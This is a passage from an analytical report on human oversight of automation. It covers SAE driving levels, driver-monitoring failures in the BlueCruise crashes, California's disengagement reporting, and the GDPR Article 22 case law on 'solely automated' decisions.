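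Germany goes further by changing the driver's duties. Since 2017, its Road Traffic Act has let a driver using a "highly or fully automated" driving function turn away from the traffic and the controls. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the function can no longer be used as intended. "Highly automated" comes from the German scale that SAE adapted and corresponds roughly to Level 3. The permission does not cover Level 2 systems. Watching a film on the car's screen could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on which function is on, even if the car is driving the same way on the same road.

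### What a manufacturer gains by declaring Level 2

The manufacturer decides a driving system's level based on what it intends the system and the driver to do. SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured" and accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify one.

A carmaker that declares its system Level 2 has to file fewer crash reports. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on systems at Levels 3 to 5, and 2,615 of them are monthly reports on minor crashes, which makers of Level 2 systems don't have to file. Each report takes about two hours, so the labour saved is trivial for a carmaker. Keeping these crashes out of a public database probably matters more. NHTSA responds that reports of minor collisions rarely contain information it can act on.

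The declaration also leaves the driver to watch the road, which the company can cite in its defence after a crash. In March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, engaged. Tesla responded that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", so the Level 2 label doesn't determine who is liable, but it supports a defence that the driver had agreed to supervise.

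A company whose cars are Level 2 can also avoid rules written for more automated cars. In 2020, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation, and California's public count of driver takeovers leaves out Level 2 cars.

A company can't turn a prototype robotaxi into a Level 2 car by putting a safety driver in it, because NHTSA's order covers any prototype that its developers intend to become an automated driving system. The advantages of Level 2 also don't show that any company chose it to get them. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, which looks more like confusion than strategy. Still, because companies sometimes get the category wrong, outsiders should be careful about relying on it.

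### "Unsafe at any level"

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that the levels themselves are part of the problem. Both had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations. Their main criticism is that Level 2 is "leftover allocation", the practice Bainbridge described in which designers automate whatever they can and give people the rest. They cite SAE's definition, under which the driver performs "the remainder" of the driving task.

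They compare a Level 2 driver to a person on a team of two where only the teammate has the instructions. This person is told that the teammate may stop at any moment, that they must then finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be entirely their fault.

According to Canellas and Haga, the tasks left to the driver don't form a job that a person can do. Drivers face the problems Bainbridge found among plant operators, who had to watch for rare failures and then take over with little understanding of the situation. Drivers must also judge when to turn the system on or off, although much of the information they need is hidden inside it. If a car has features at several levels, they have to keep track of which one is on.

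A court can hold a designer liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists knew of a systematic relationship between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer didn't take. Canellas and Haga argue that nearly 70 years of research had established such a relationship, so these crashes were foreseeable and the drivers were not solely to blame. They also cite Sheridan, who in 2018 gave the driving levels as an example of a scale that doesn't suit its setting.

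Canellas and Haga quote SAE's position that J3016 is a taxonomy and "imposes no requirements". On this view, it would be wrong to call a system unsafe because of its level, or to treat Level 4 as better than Level 2. The definition of Level 2 does not stop a manufacturer from adding a good driver monitor. Eley, King and colleagues (2024) add, in the SAE research report *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, that J3016 has changed as its users learned more.

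This is a fair defence of J3016's text but a weaker defence of how it is used. SAE lists settling questions of scope in laws and regulations, and providing a framework for technical requirements, among the document's purposes. Once NHTSA attaches duties to a level, a definition that was only descriptive determines what companies have to do. But abolishing Level 2 as a category would not take Level 2 cars off the road. The research Canellas and Haga cite is mostly about what happens when people supervise machines, which would happen whatever the category was called. That research makes a stronger case for requirements on Level 2 systems than for abandoning the levels.

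### What drivers do under partial automation

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare Level 2 driving with manual driving. Nineteen studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. To assess mental workload, Vasta and Biondi combined questionnaires, reaction times to a signal every few seconds, and physical signs such as heart rate.

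They found no significant difference in workload. But with the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do other things, such as texting or using the radio.

The workload result is at most weak evidence against Canellas and Haga, who expected long lulls broken by sudden spikes. Some of the earlier research found Level 2 driving less demanding, while one study found it more demanding and attributed this to the strain of supervising for a long time. An average effect near zero can hide both. Vasta and Biondi also excluded studies that looked only at takeovers, where a spike would appear.

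The finding on glances matters more for oversight, because Level 2 leaves the driver the job of watching the road. The earlier studies disagreed here too. One found slightly longer looks at the touchscreen but no increase in the total time drivers spent looking away. Drivers may also make the extra glances when the road is empty, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how many hazards they missed. It does show that relieving drivers of steering doesn't make them put the spare effort into watching.

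### How a car measures attention

A Level 2 car can measure a driver's attention only indirectly. Older systems sense slight turns of the steering wheel, which detects a hand but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera to estimate the direction of the driver's head and eyes. The two crashes in NTSB's 2026 report show how such a camera can work as intended and still miss an inattentive driver.

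Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A camera on the steering column sorts the driver's gaze into zones, and only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five straight seconds, the car gives a visual warning, usually with a chime. The warnings escalate, and if the driver still doesn't look back at the windshield, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

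The timer was the weak point because any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset it to zero. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the journey with their eyes off the road without triggering a warning.

A driver in San Antonio, Texas, did something similar on a smaller scale in February 2024, when he hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He had received two warnings in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of those seconds looking away.

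The stopped car was avoidable, since the driver in front of the Ford had just swerved around it. But the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid braking for false alarms such as signs and bridges. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention this limit. The driver could have braked at any time, but he may not have known that braking was entirely up to him in this situation.

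A week later, in Philadelphia, a Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed both their drivers. The camera had recorded the Ford's driver as looking at the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before the crash showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and had him look at a phone there. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, because the camera could measure the angle of his eyes but couldn't detect what was in front of them. The Ford's driver was also impaired by alcohol, which the monitor wasn't designed to detect.

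In a statement to CarPro, quoted in *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about Ford's design choices.

The United States has no federal performance standard for these monitors, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to require monitors that keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for in-car screens recommend that no single look away from the road last longer than two seconds. The European Union requires new cars to warn distracted drivers, with a limit of 3.5 seconds of looking away at motorway speeds. The San Antonio driver exceeded both limits with the long looks away that set off his two warnings, but none of his glances in the last five seconds exceeded either. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new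 cars in Europe, comes closer to covering such glances by requiring cars with its top ratings to detect repeated short glances that add up.

Counting accumulated glances would probably have caught the San Antonio driver, but not the one in Philadelphia, whose eyes were on the road. It also can't detect someone who looks at the road while thinking about something else. A more direct measure would be how often drivers respond to hazards the automation misses, but manufacturers can't put stopped cars on a motorway to test this.

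Investigators need access to the data a car records. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and only then reported it to NHTSA. The monitor kept five seconds of data from before each crash, and reading it required a special tool and Ford's cooperation. The NTSB noted that without Ford's help, it and the local police could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

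## California's public count of driver takeovers, 2014 to 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing self-driving cars. For about twelve years, it required companies testing these cars to report every "disengagement", roughly any time the automation switched off or the test driver took over. The DMV published the reports annually. In April 2026, it replaced this count with a narrower one.

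### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered cases where autonomous mode switched off because the technology failed, and cases where "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to switch it off and take control immediately. For cars without a driver, the second category covered cases where the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required deactivation.

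Companies reported once a year. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. They also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

The reporting duty applied to companies testing on California's public roads at SAE Level 3 or above. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports left out driving on private roads, in other states, and in simulations, as well as any driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. The count therefore covered cars in testing but not the robotaxis that paying passengers used.

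The word "requires" left companies to decide whether a takeover had been necessary. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that each company used its own definition. Waymo, Google's sister company, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened and left out the takeovers where nothing bad would have followed.

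### Miles per disengagement

The reports made it possible to calculate miles driven per disengagement. The 2016 figures below come from *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, published by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, with miles per disengagement added.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
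| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 146 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |
| Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |

BMW ranked second based on a single disengagement in 638 miles. If disengagements happen at random and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for BMW's true average runs from about 115 to about 25,000 miles per disengagement. A second disengagement would have halved BMW's figure.

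Waymo's and Cruise's numbers are large enough to make chance a minor problem, but they still can't show whose software was better. Suppose a company drives 10,000 miles in a busy city. A careful driver takes over in all 50 situations where the car would have hit something or broken a traffic law, and another 150 times when the car would have handled the situation without help. The company reports all 200 takeovers, or 50 miles per disengagement.

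The company could improve this figure by moving half of the driving to an empty motorway. If the car needs a takeover there only once in 1,000 miles, the total falls to 105 takeovers and the figure rises to 95 miles per takeover, though the software is unchanged. Readers of the reports couldn't correct for this, because companies listed the kind of road for each disengagement but not the miles they drove on each kind.

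A driver who is slower to take over would raise the figure even more. In the city, this driver waits to see whether the car will correct itself, and so makes only 5 unnecessary takeovers but also misses 5 of the 50 necessary ones. The total falls to 50 takeovers, or 200 miles per disengagement. The company could have reached the same figure by keeping the careful driver and making the software four times as reliable.

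The arithmetic can be written as

miles per disengagement = 1 / (*n* × *c* + *f*)

where *n* is the number of situations per mile that need a takeover, *c* is the driver's catch rate in those situations, and *f* is the number of unnecessary takeovers per mile. The careful driver has an *n* of 0.005, a *c* of 1 and an *f* of 0.015. For the slower driver, *c* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.0005. Good software lowers *n*, an inattentive driver lowers *c* and a bold one lowers *f*, and the published figure improves in all three cases.

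### What twelve years of reports showed

In the last full reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. When the DMV released the reports, it said it had not designed them for comparing companies.

Khan and colleagues analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers began 7,279 of the 8,216 disengagements in 2022 and 5,495 of the 6,562 in 2023, or 86 per cent overall. In many of these cases the driver was being cautious, since companies had told their drivers to take over if they had any doubt. The reports don't show how many of the takeovers were necessary.

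A few companies accounted for most of the totals. Apple filed 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023. An earlier study, which Khan and colleagues summarise, counted 159,840 disengagements in 3.67 million miles between 2014 and 2018, an average of one every 23 miles. Two companies filed about 147,000 of them. The researchers excluded those reports because the companies had described every driver takeover the same way, as "operator takeover".

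Stock phrases were still common, and Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions of a cause among the 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023. Errors in planning the car's path accounted for 30 per cent of reports in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. Companies had entered and left the programme, and those that stayed had changed how they described events, so the drop does not necessarily mean that cars had become better at planning.

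### Critics who filed reports and critics who didn't

Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* describes an essay in which Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, attacked the count. He wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users, or from the instinct that makes a nervous passenger want to grab the wheel. He also accused companies of choosing demonstration routes without cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down. Cruise had to file disengagement reports, so it had an interest in discrediting them.

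But people who had no reports to file made similar complaints. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, called comparisons between companies' rates "worse than meaningless". He said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and even better by driving plenty of easy motorway miles in the state and doing his real testing elsewhere.

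A safety researcher's 2020 essay, *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, explains how the count could make testing more dangerous. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to be more lenient with the car. In the essay's example, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The driver knows the company wants few disengagements, sees no other traffic and lets the car go through, so the company has no disengagement to report. The essay also criticises using simulations to decide which takeovers to report. If a simulation shows that the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch, a company that counts only collisions would leave the takeover out.

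These examples are hypothetical, and the essay does not accuse any company of deliberately discouraging caution. Khan and colleagues describe instructions to take over whenever in doubt, which suggests that at least some companies did not discourage it. The critics showed that the count created a bad incentive, but not how often anyone acted on it.

Consumer Watchdog, which also had no reports to file, wanted the count to continue. It used the 2016 reports to argue that the cars weren't ready to operate without a human driver. John Simpson, who ran its privacy project, called the reports "the only way the public can find out what's happening" when companies test on public roads. In 2018, when twenty companies had to report on the previous year, the group said crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing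 Technology International.

This argument depends less on comparing companies. Mercedes-Benz test drivers had to take over every two miles in 2016, and caution alone is unlikely to explain a rate that high. The descriptions of takeovers were also useful because they revealed trouble with construction zones, emergency vehicles and traffic lights, whatever the overall rate. But Consumer Watchdog overstated its case when it said that Waymo's technology "failed" 124 times, because a driver's takeover doesn't prove that the car would have failed. A low count also wouldn't have shown that a car was ready to drive without a test driver.

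### From a wider count to a narrower one

The DMV first tried to fix the count. In April 2025, it proposed that companies report monthly and include every occasion when the test driver thought it appropriate to switch off autonomous mode (California DMV, 2025). Under the proposal, companies could leave out planned tests but could no longer leave out a takeover because a simulation had shown it to be harmless. They would also have had to name the software version and choose a cause from a fixed list.

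This would have given companies less room to define disengagements for themselves, but it would have penalised cautious drivers even more. Companies also had other objections. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, had questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety in its comments on an earlier draft. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) records that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and preferred measures such as collision rates compared with those of human drivers. The DMV accepted the industry's recommendation to abolish disengagement reports.

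The California DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV explained that it had removed the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. That description is broader than the rule's wording and closer to the DMV's abandoned proposal, though many companies did report precautionary takeovers.

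A company must now report when a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report monthly, giving the time, place and cause. They must include a failure even if a simulation predicted a harmless outcome. The regulations took effect on 28 April, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA* (2026), and the new reports became compulsory 120 days later, on 26 August.

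California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the other data that companies must report: miles driven, collisions, hard braking, and occasions when a driverless car gets stuck. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The business group SVLG welcomed the end of disengagement reports but called the amount of data "highly burdensome for a developing industry".

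### What the narrower measure gains and loses

The main gain is that a driver who takes over when in doubt no longer makes the company's figures worse. The new measure removes *f* from the formula. The monthly reports will also be more timely, and the ban on filtering by simulation means companies can no longer use it to discard near misses. Industry was not alone in wanting to end disengagement reports, since the 2020 essay had also urged governments to stop requiring them.

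The loss depends on how companies read "malfunction". A car can misjudge a cyclist's path even when every part works as designed. A study of the 2021 reports, which Khan and colleagues also summarise, attributed 69 per cent of disengagements to such limits in the system's abilities and only 14 per cent to faults. If companies read the new rule strictly, they could leave out most of the events they used to report. A broader reading is possible, because the definition includes degraded performance and the list of causes includes weather and the actions of other road users. But companies will make the first judgement, much as they used to decide what safe operation required.

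Precautionary takeovers also provide information that the new reports will omit. Repeated takeovers at the same junction may mean the car handles it badly, even if no single takeover prevented a crash. The new reports also no longer show who or what began the disengagement, so an outsider can't tell whether the driver responded to an alarm from the car or noticed the error without one.

The new measure still depends on the share of failures that the test driver catches. The California DMV says the reporting duty applies only when the driver takes over, so a failure the driver misses isn't counted. It may appear in other records if it leads to a crash, hard braking or a police notice. Those records are valuable because they don't depend on the driver taking over. But a car that runs a red light on an empty street at night would probably not appear in any of them.

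The new rules also define the test driver's job as watching the road, supervising the car and its automation, and being able to take over immediately. None of the new reports measures how well drivers do this.

Interpreting a count of overrides, in a car or anywhere else, requires knowing how often the person should have intervened. Two hundred takeovers could mean that drivers supervised a bad system well or that they were nervous about a good one. Waymo tried to find out which takeovers were necessary by running simulations. But Waymo chose the threshold for harm itself, and the simulations started from takeovers, so they could not find the moments when a driver should have acted and didn't. Independent reviewers could estimate how many such moments there were by examining a random sample of recordings from test drives, including the hours in which the driver never touched the controls.

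## The data protection test of whether a decision is solely automated

In European data protection law, people's right to challenge a decision can depend on whether another person took part in making it. The rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so courts have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

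### What Article 22 gives and what a click could remove

The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out how Article 22 of the GDPR works. People have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may make such a decision only when a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

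When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

These rules apply only if a decision is "solely" automated. Suppose a bank uses software alone to refuse loans. It needs one of the three justifications, an explanation of its scoring and staff to handle objections. The bank then hires an officer to approve each refusal with a click. At four seconds a click, one officer can approve 900 refusals an hour. If the click counts as human involvement, the bank no longer owes applicants any of the special duties, even though it refuses the same people for the same reasons.

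The applicants would still have some protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, says that other laws often require human review and transparency where Article 22 doesn't apply. It also says that human review has two roles in data protection law. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated, and review afterwards is one of the things a person can demand if it is. An officer who reviews a case before the decision could therefore remove the applicant's Article 22 rights, including the right to a review afterwards.

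### Why the law needs a line

The argument that people need to know whether a rule applies is especially strong when the rule gives them a right. A bank could not sensibly tell an applicant that its refusal was 70 per cent automated and that she has 70 per cent of a right to object. She also can't see how the bank handled her file, so if her rights varied with how much attention an officer gave it, she would not know what she could ask for.

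Companies need a clear threshold for human involvement at least as much. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, so a bank can break the law on the first day its system runs. It would be unfair to fine the bank for too little human involvement if nobody had specified how much was required.

This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a threshold provides certainty only if people can tell which side of it they are on. Britain's ICO has found that organisations are unsure which decisions the rules cover. There could also be more than one threshold. NHTSA attaches different crash-reporting duties to different groups of driving automation levels, and a privacy regulator could similarly impose some duties on companies with weak human review and more on those with none. Each duty would still need its own cut-off.

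### What Uber said its staff did

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued in the Dutch courts that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said that a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, the court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

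On paper, this was a strong form of oversight, since either employee could save a driver's account by disagreeing. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the protocols also required staff to analyse facts and circumstances beyond what the software had provided.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Accounts of the ruling mention several things that the judges looked for and didn't find:

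- an explanation of how the employees' work had influenced the decisions
- examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent
- clear information about the employees' qualifications, a gap reported by the trade publication TaxiPoint
- any sign that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

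The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. BDK Advokati reports that the interview made it "sufficiently plausible" to the court that a human had really intervened.

The two courts applied the same test to much the same description of Uber's process and reached opposite answers, mostly because they required different evidence. The first court accepted an account of what the staff were supposed to do, whereas the appeal court wanted to know what they had done. The appeal court was also interested in numbers of cases, which is close to asking for an override rate, since a team that investigates properly should sometimes find that the software was wrong and restore the account.

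An interview is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that a reviewer paid attention. One employee might phone a driver after making up their mind, while another might spend an hour on the trip records and find the software's mistake without ever speaking to the driver. The court had little other evidence because Uber hadn't provided records that would show whether a reviewer had been careful.

Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner acted for the drivers, describes three linked judgments involving Uber and its rival Ola Cabs. According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers wanted to know about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides. Fountain Court Chambers also reports that the lower court had already held that an algorithm's deductions from one Ola driver's earnings were an automated decision. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights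 win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the appeal judges also counted fraud scores and ride allocation as automated decisions. These decisions are harder to defend by pointing to a human reviewer, since nobody could study each ride before a driver gets the offer.

The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

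### When a credit score is the decision

The Uber reviewers worked for the company whose software flagged the drivers, whereas in the German case that went to the CJEU, one company ran the software and the human worked for another.

SCHUFA is a credit agency that gives banks a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, in effect pointing to the lender's staff as the humans in the loop.

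The judges divided Article 22 into three conditions, all of which must hold.

1. **There must be a decision.** The court interpreted this broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** A German court had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

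So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency makes an automated decision by calculating it. The agency then needs one of the three justifications, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

The court's practical reason was that any other reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but could say it had decided nothing, and the bank that made the decision usually couldn't explain the score. An applicant could go back and forth between them without learning why she had been refused. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted how much the court relied on the German judges' description of what lenders do.

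That description is a matter of degree. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and decisions can agree with scores at a high rate whether or not the people making them rely strongly on the scores. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its officers may look only at the score, except for three customers they happen to know, or they may check everyone's income and debts and conclude that the score was right about 97 of them. To find out which, the bank could put false scores on a few finished files and see whether officers still reach the right answer.

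The judgment also makes an agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. A score could be an automated decision if the bank that receives it follows it blindly and mere information otherwise, and the agency may not know which banks follow its scores blindly.

### Suspending first and reviewing later

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the information rules of the GDPR. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it was the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

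The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in three kinds of decision at Uber, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement from its French counterpart, CNIL. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, temporarily suspended those with low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The regulator therefore didn't have to judge the quality of a human review.

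Uber disputes part of this. In a Reuters report reposted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the temporary ones remain a problem. A later human review can restore a driver's account but can't recover the fares lost in the meantime. The regulator therefore treated the suspension as a decision in its own right, much as the CJEU did with the credit score. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed such decisions first.

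A platform such as Uber that suspects a driver of stealing from passengers may want to act within minutes, and a short automatic block followed by a prompt review could be sensible. Article 22 allows this only under one of the three justifications and with the safeguards. A later review doesn't exempt Uber from those requirements.

Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective action, concerns decisions that software makes far more often. A foundation claims that Uber breaks Article 22 each time its software assigns a ride to a driver or sets the driver's pay for it.

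### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The parallel provisions for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same definition.

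The Act also changed the rules for decisions that are solely automated. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's summary of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". British companies can now fully automate many significant decisions if they provide the safeguards, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, explains that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

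This might reduce the temptation to invent a human step. A British bank that admits its refusals are automatic no longer risks falling under a general ban, so it has less to gain from the officer who clicks 900 times an hour. It still has some incentive to keep the officer, because it would not have to handle challenges if the clicks counted as human involvement.

The regulator, the ICO, published its draft guidance on the new test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026, and was still treating it as a draft in May. A summary by the law firm Wiggin, *Automated decision-making*, reduces the guidance to three questions: whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. The ICO proposes defining "decision" broadly, as the CJEU did.

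For a decision not to count as solely automated, human involvement has to be active and genuine. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that an employer must make sure someone can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. A manager who can only reopen rejected job applications at the end of the month would fail the first requirement, however carefully she reads them, because the rejections would already have taken effect.

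### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulations contain a more explicit test. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

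- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. People will then have the right to be notified before a business uses the technology, to get an explanation and, with some exceptions, to opt out.

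An officer who clicks every four seconds would probably fail the second requirement. But if a reviewer meets all three, the rules don't cover the decision, even if the software's recommendation carries great weight. In 2024, the state's privacy agency had proposed a draft closer to the SCHUFA judgment, covering technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. It dropped that wording after businesses objected.

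### Matters of degree behind a yes-or-no answer

The table sorts the factors in these tests by the feature of oversight they concern.

| Feature | Factor | Who uses it | How it can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the reviewer may change the outcome | ICO, California | Freely, only with a manager's consent, or not at all |
| Attention | Whether the reviewer examines other relevant information | California | From a glance at the score to a full investigation |
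| Attention | Whether the reviewer hears the person's side first | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | From no contact to a personal interview |
| Attention, indirectly | How far the outcome follows a score or profile | CJEU, UK Act | From one input among many to near-automatic agreement |
| Override ability | Whether the reviewer understands the output or has suitable qualifications | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, California | From no training to expert knowledge |
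| Override ability | Whether the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect | ICO, Dutch data protection authority | From ample time to none |

Reliance on a score can fall under more than one feature of human involvement. An officer may follow the software because she didn't check its score, because her manager doesn't let her disagree, or because she can't tell when it is wrong. Her rate of agreement with the software would be the same in all three cases, though each needs a different remedy.

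Almost every factor here is a matter of degree, but the court or regulator must answer yes or no. Courts and regulators also combine the factors differently. California requires a reviewer to meet all of its conditions, so a reviewer who lacks authority fails the test, however careful they are. The Amsterdam court took a less formal approach, and a single interview was enough to change the outcome for the fourth driver.

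Someone who learns only that a decision was "not solely automated" learns very little about the human involvement, because the description is equally true of a bank whose officers investigate every applicant and one that has just enough review to satisfy a judge. A company that kept records on each factor would be better able to defend itself than Uber was, and could also give those records to people outside court.

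### What makes oversight effective

A reviewer can meet the legal test for meaningful human involvement and still be bad at catching errors. For example, a reviewer with full authority might read every file carefully but, because of prejudice or bad training, override the software mainly when it is right. That involvement would be meaningful under the test but would make the decisions worse. Article 22 of the GDPR mostly determines which rights apply, while the EU AI Act sets separate duties for overseeing high-risk systems.

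EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which sets out the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier, instead calls oversight "effective" when human involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation.

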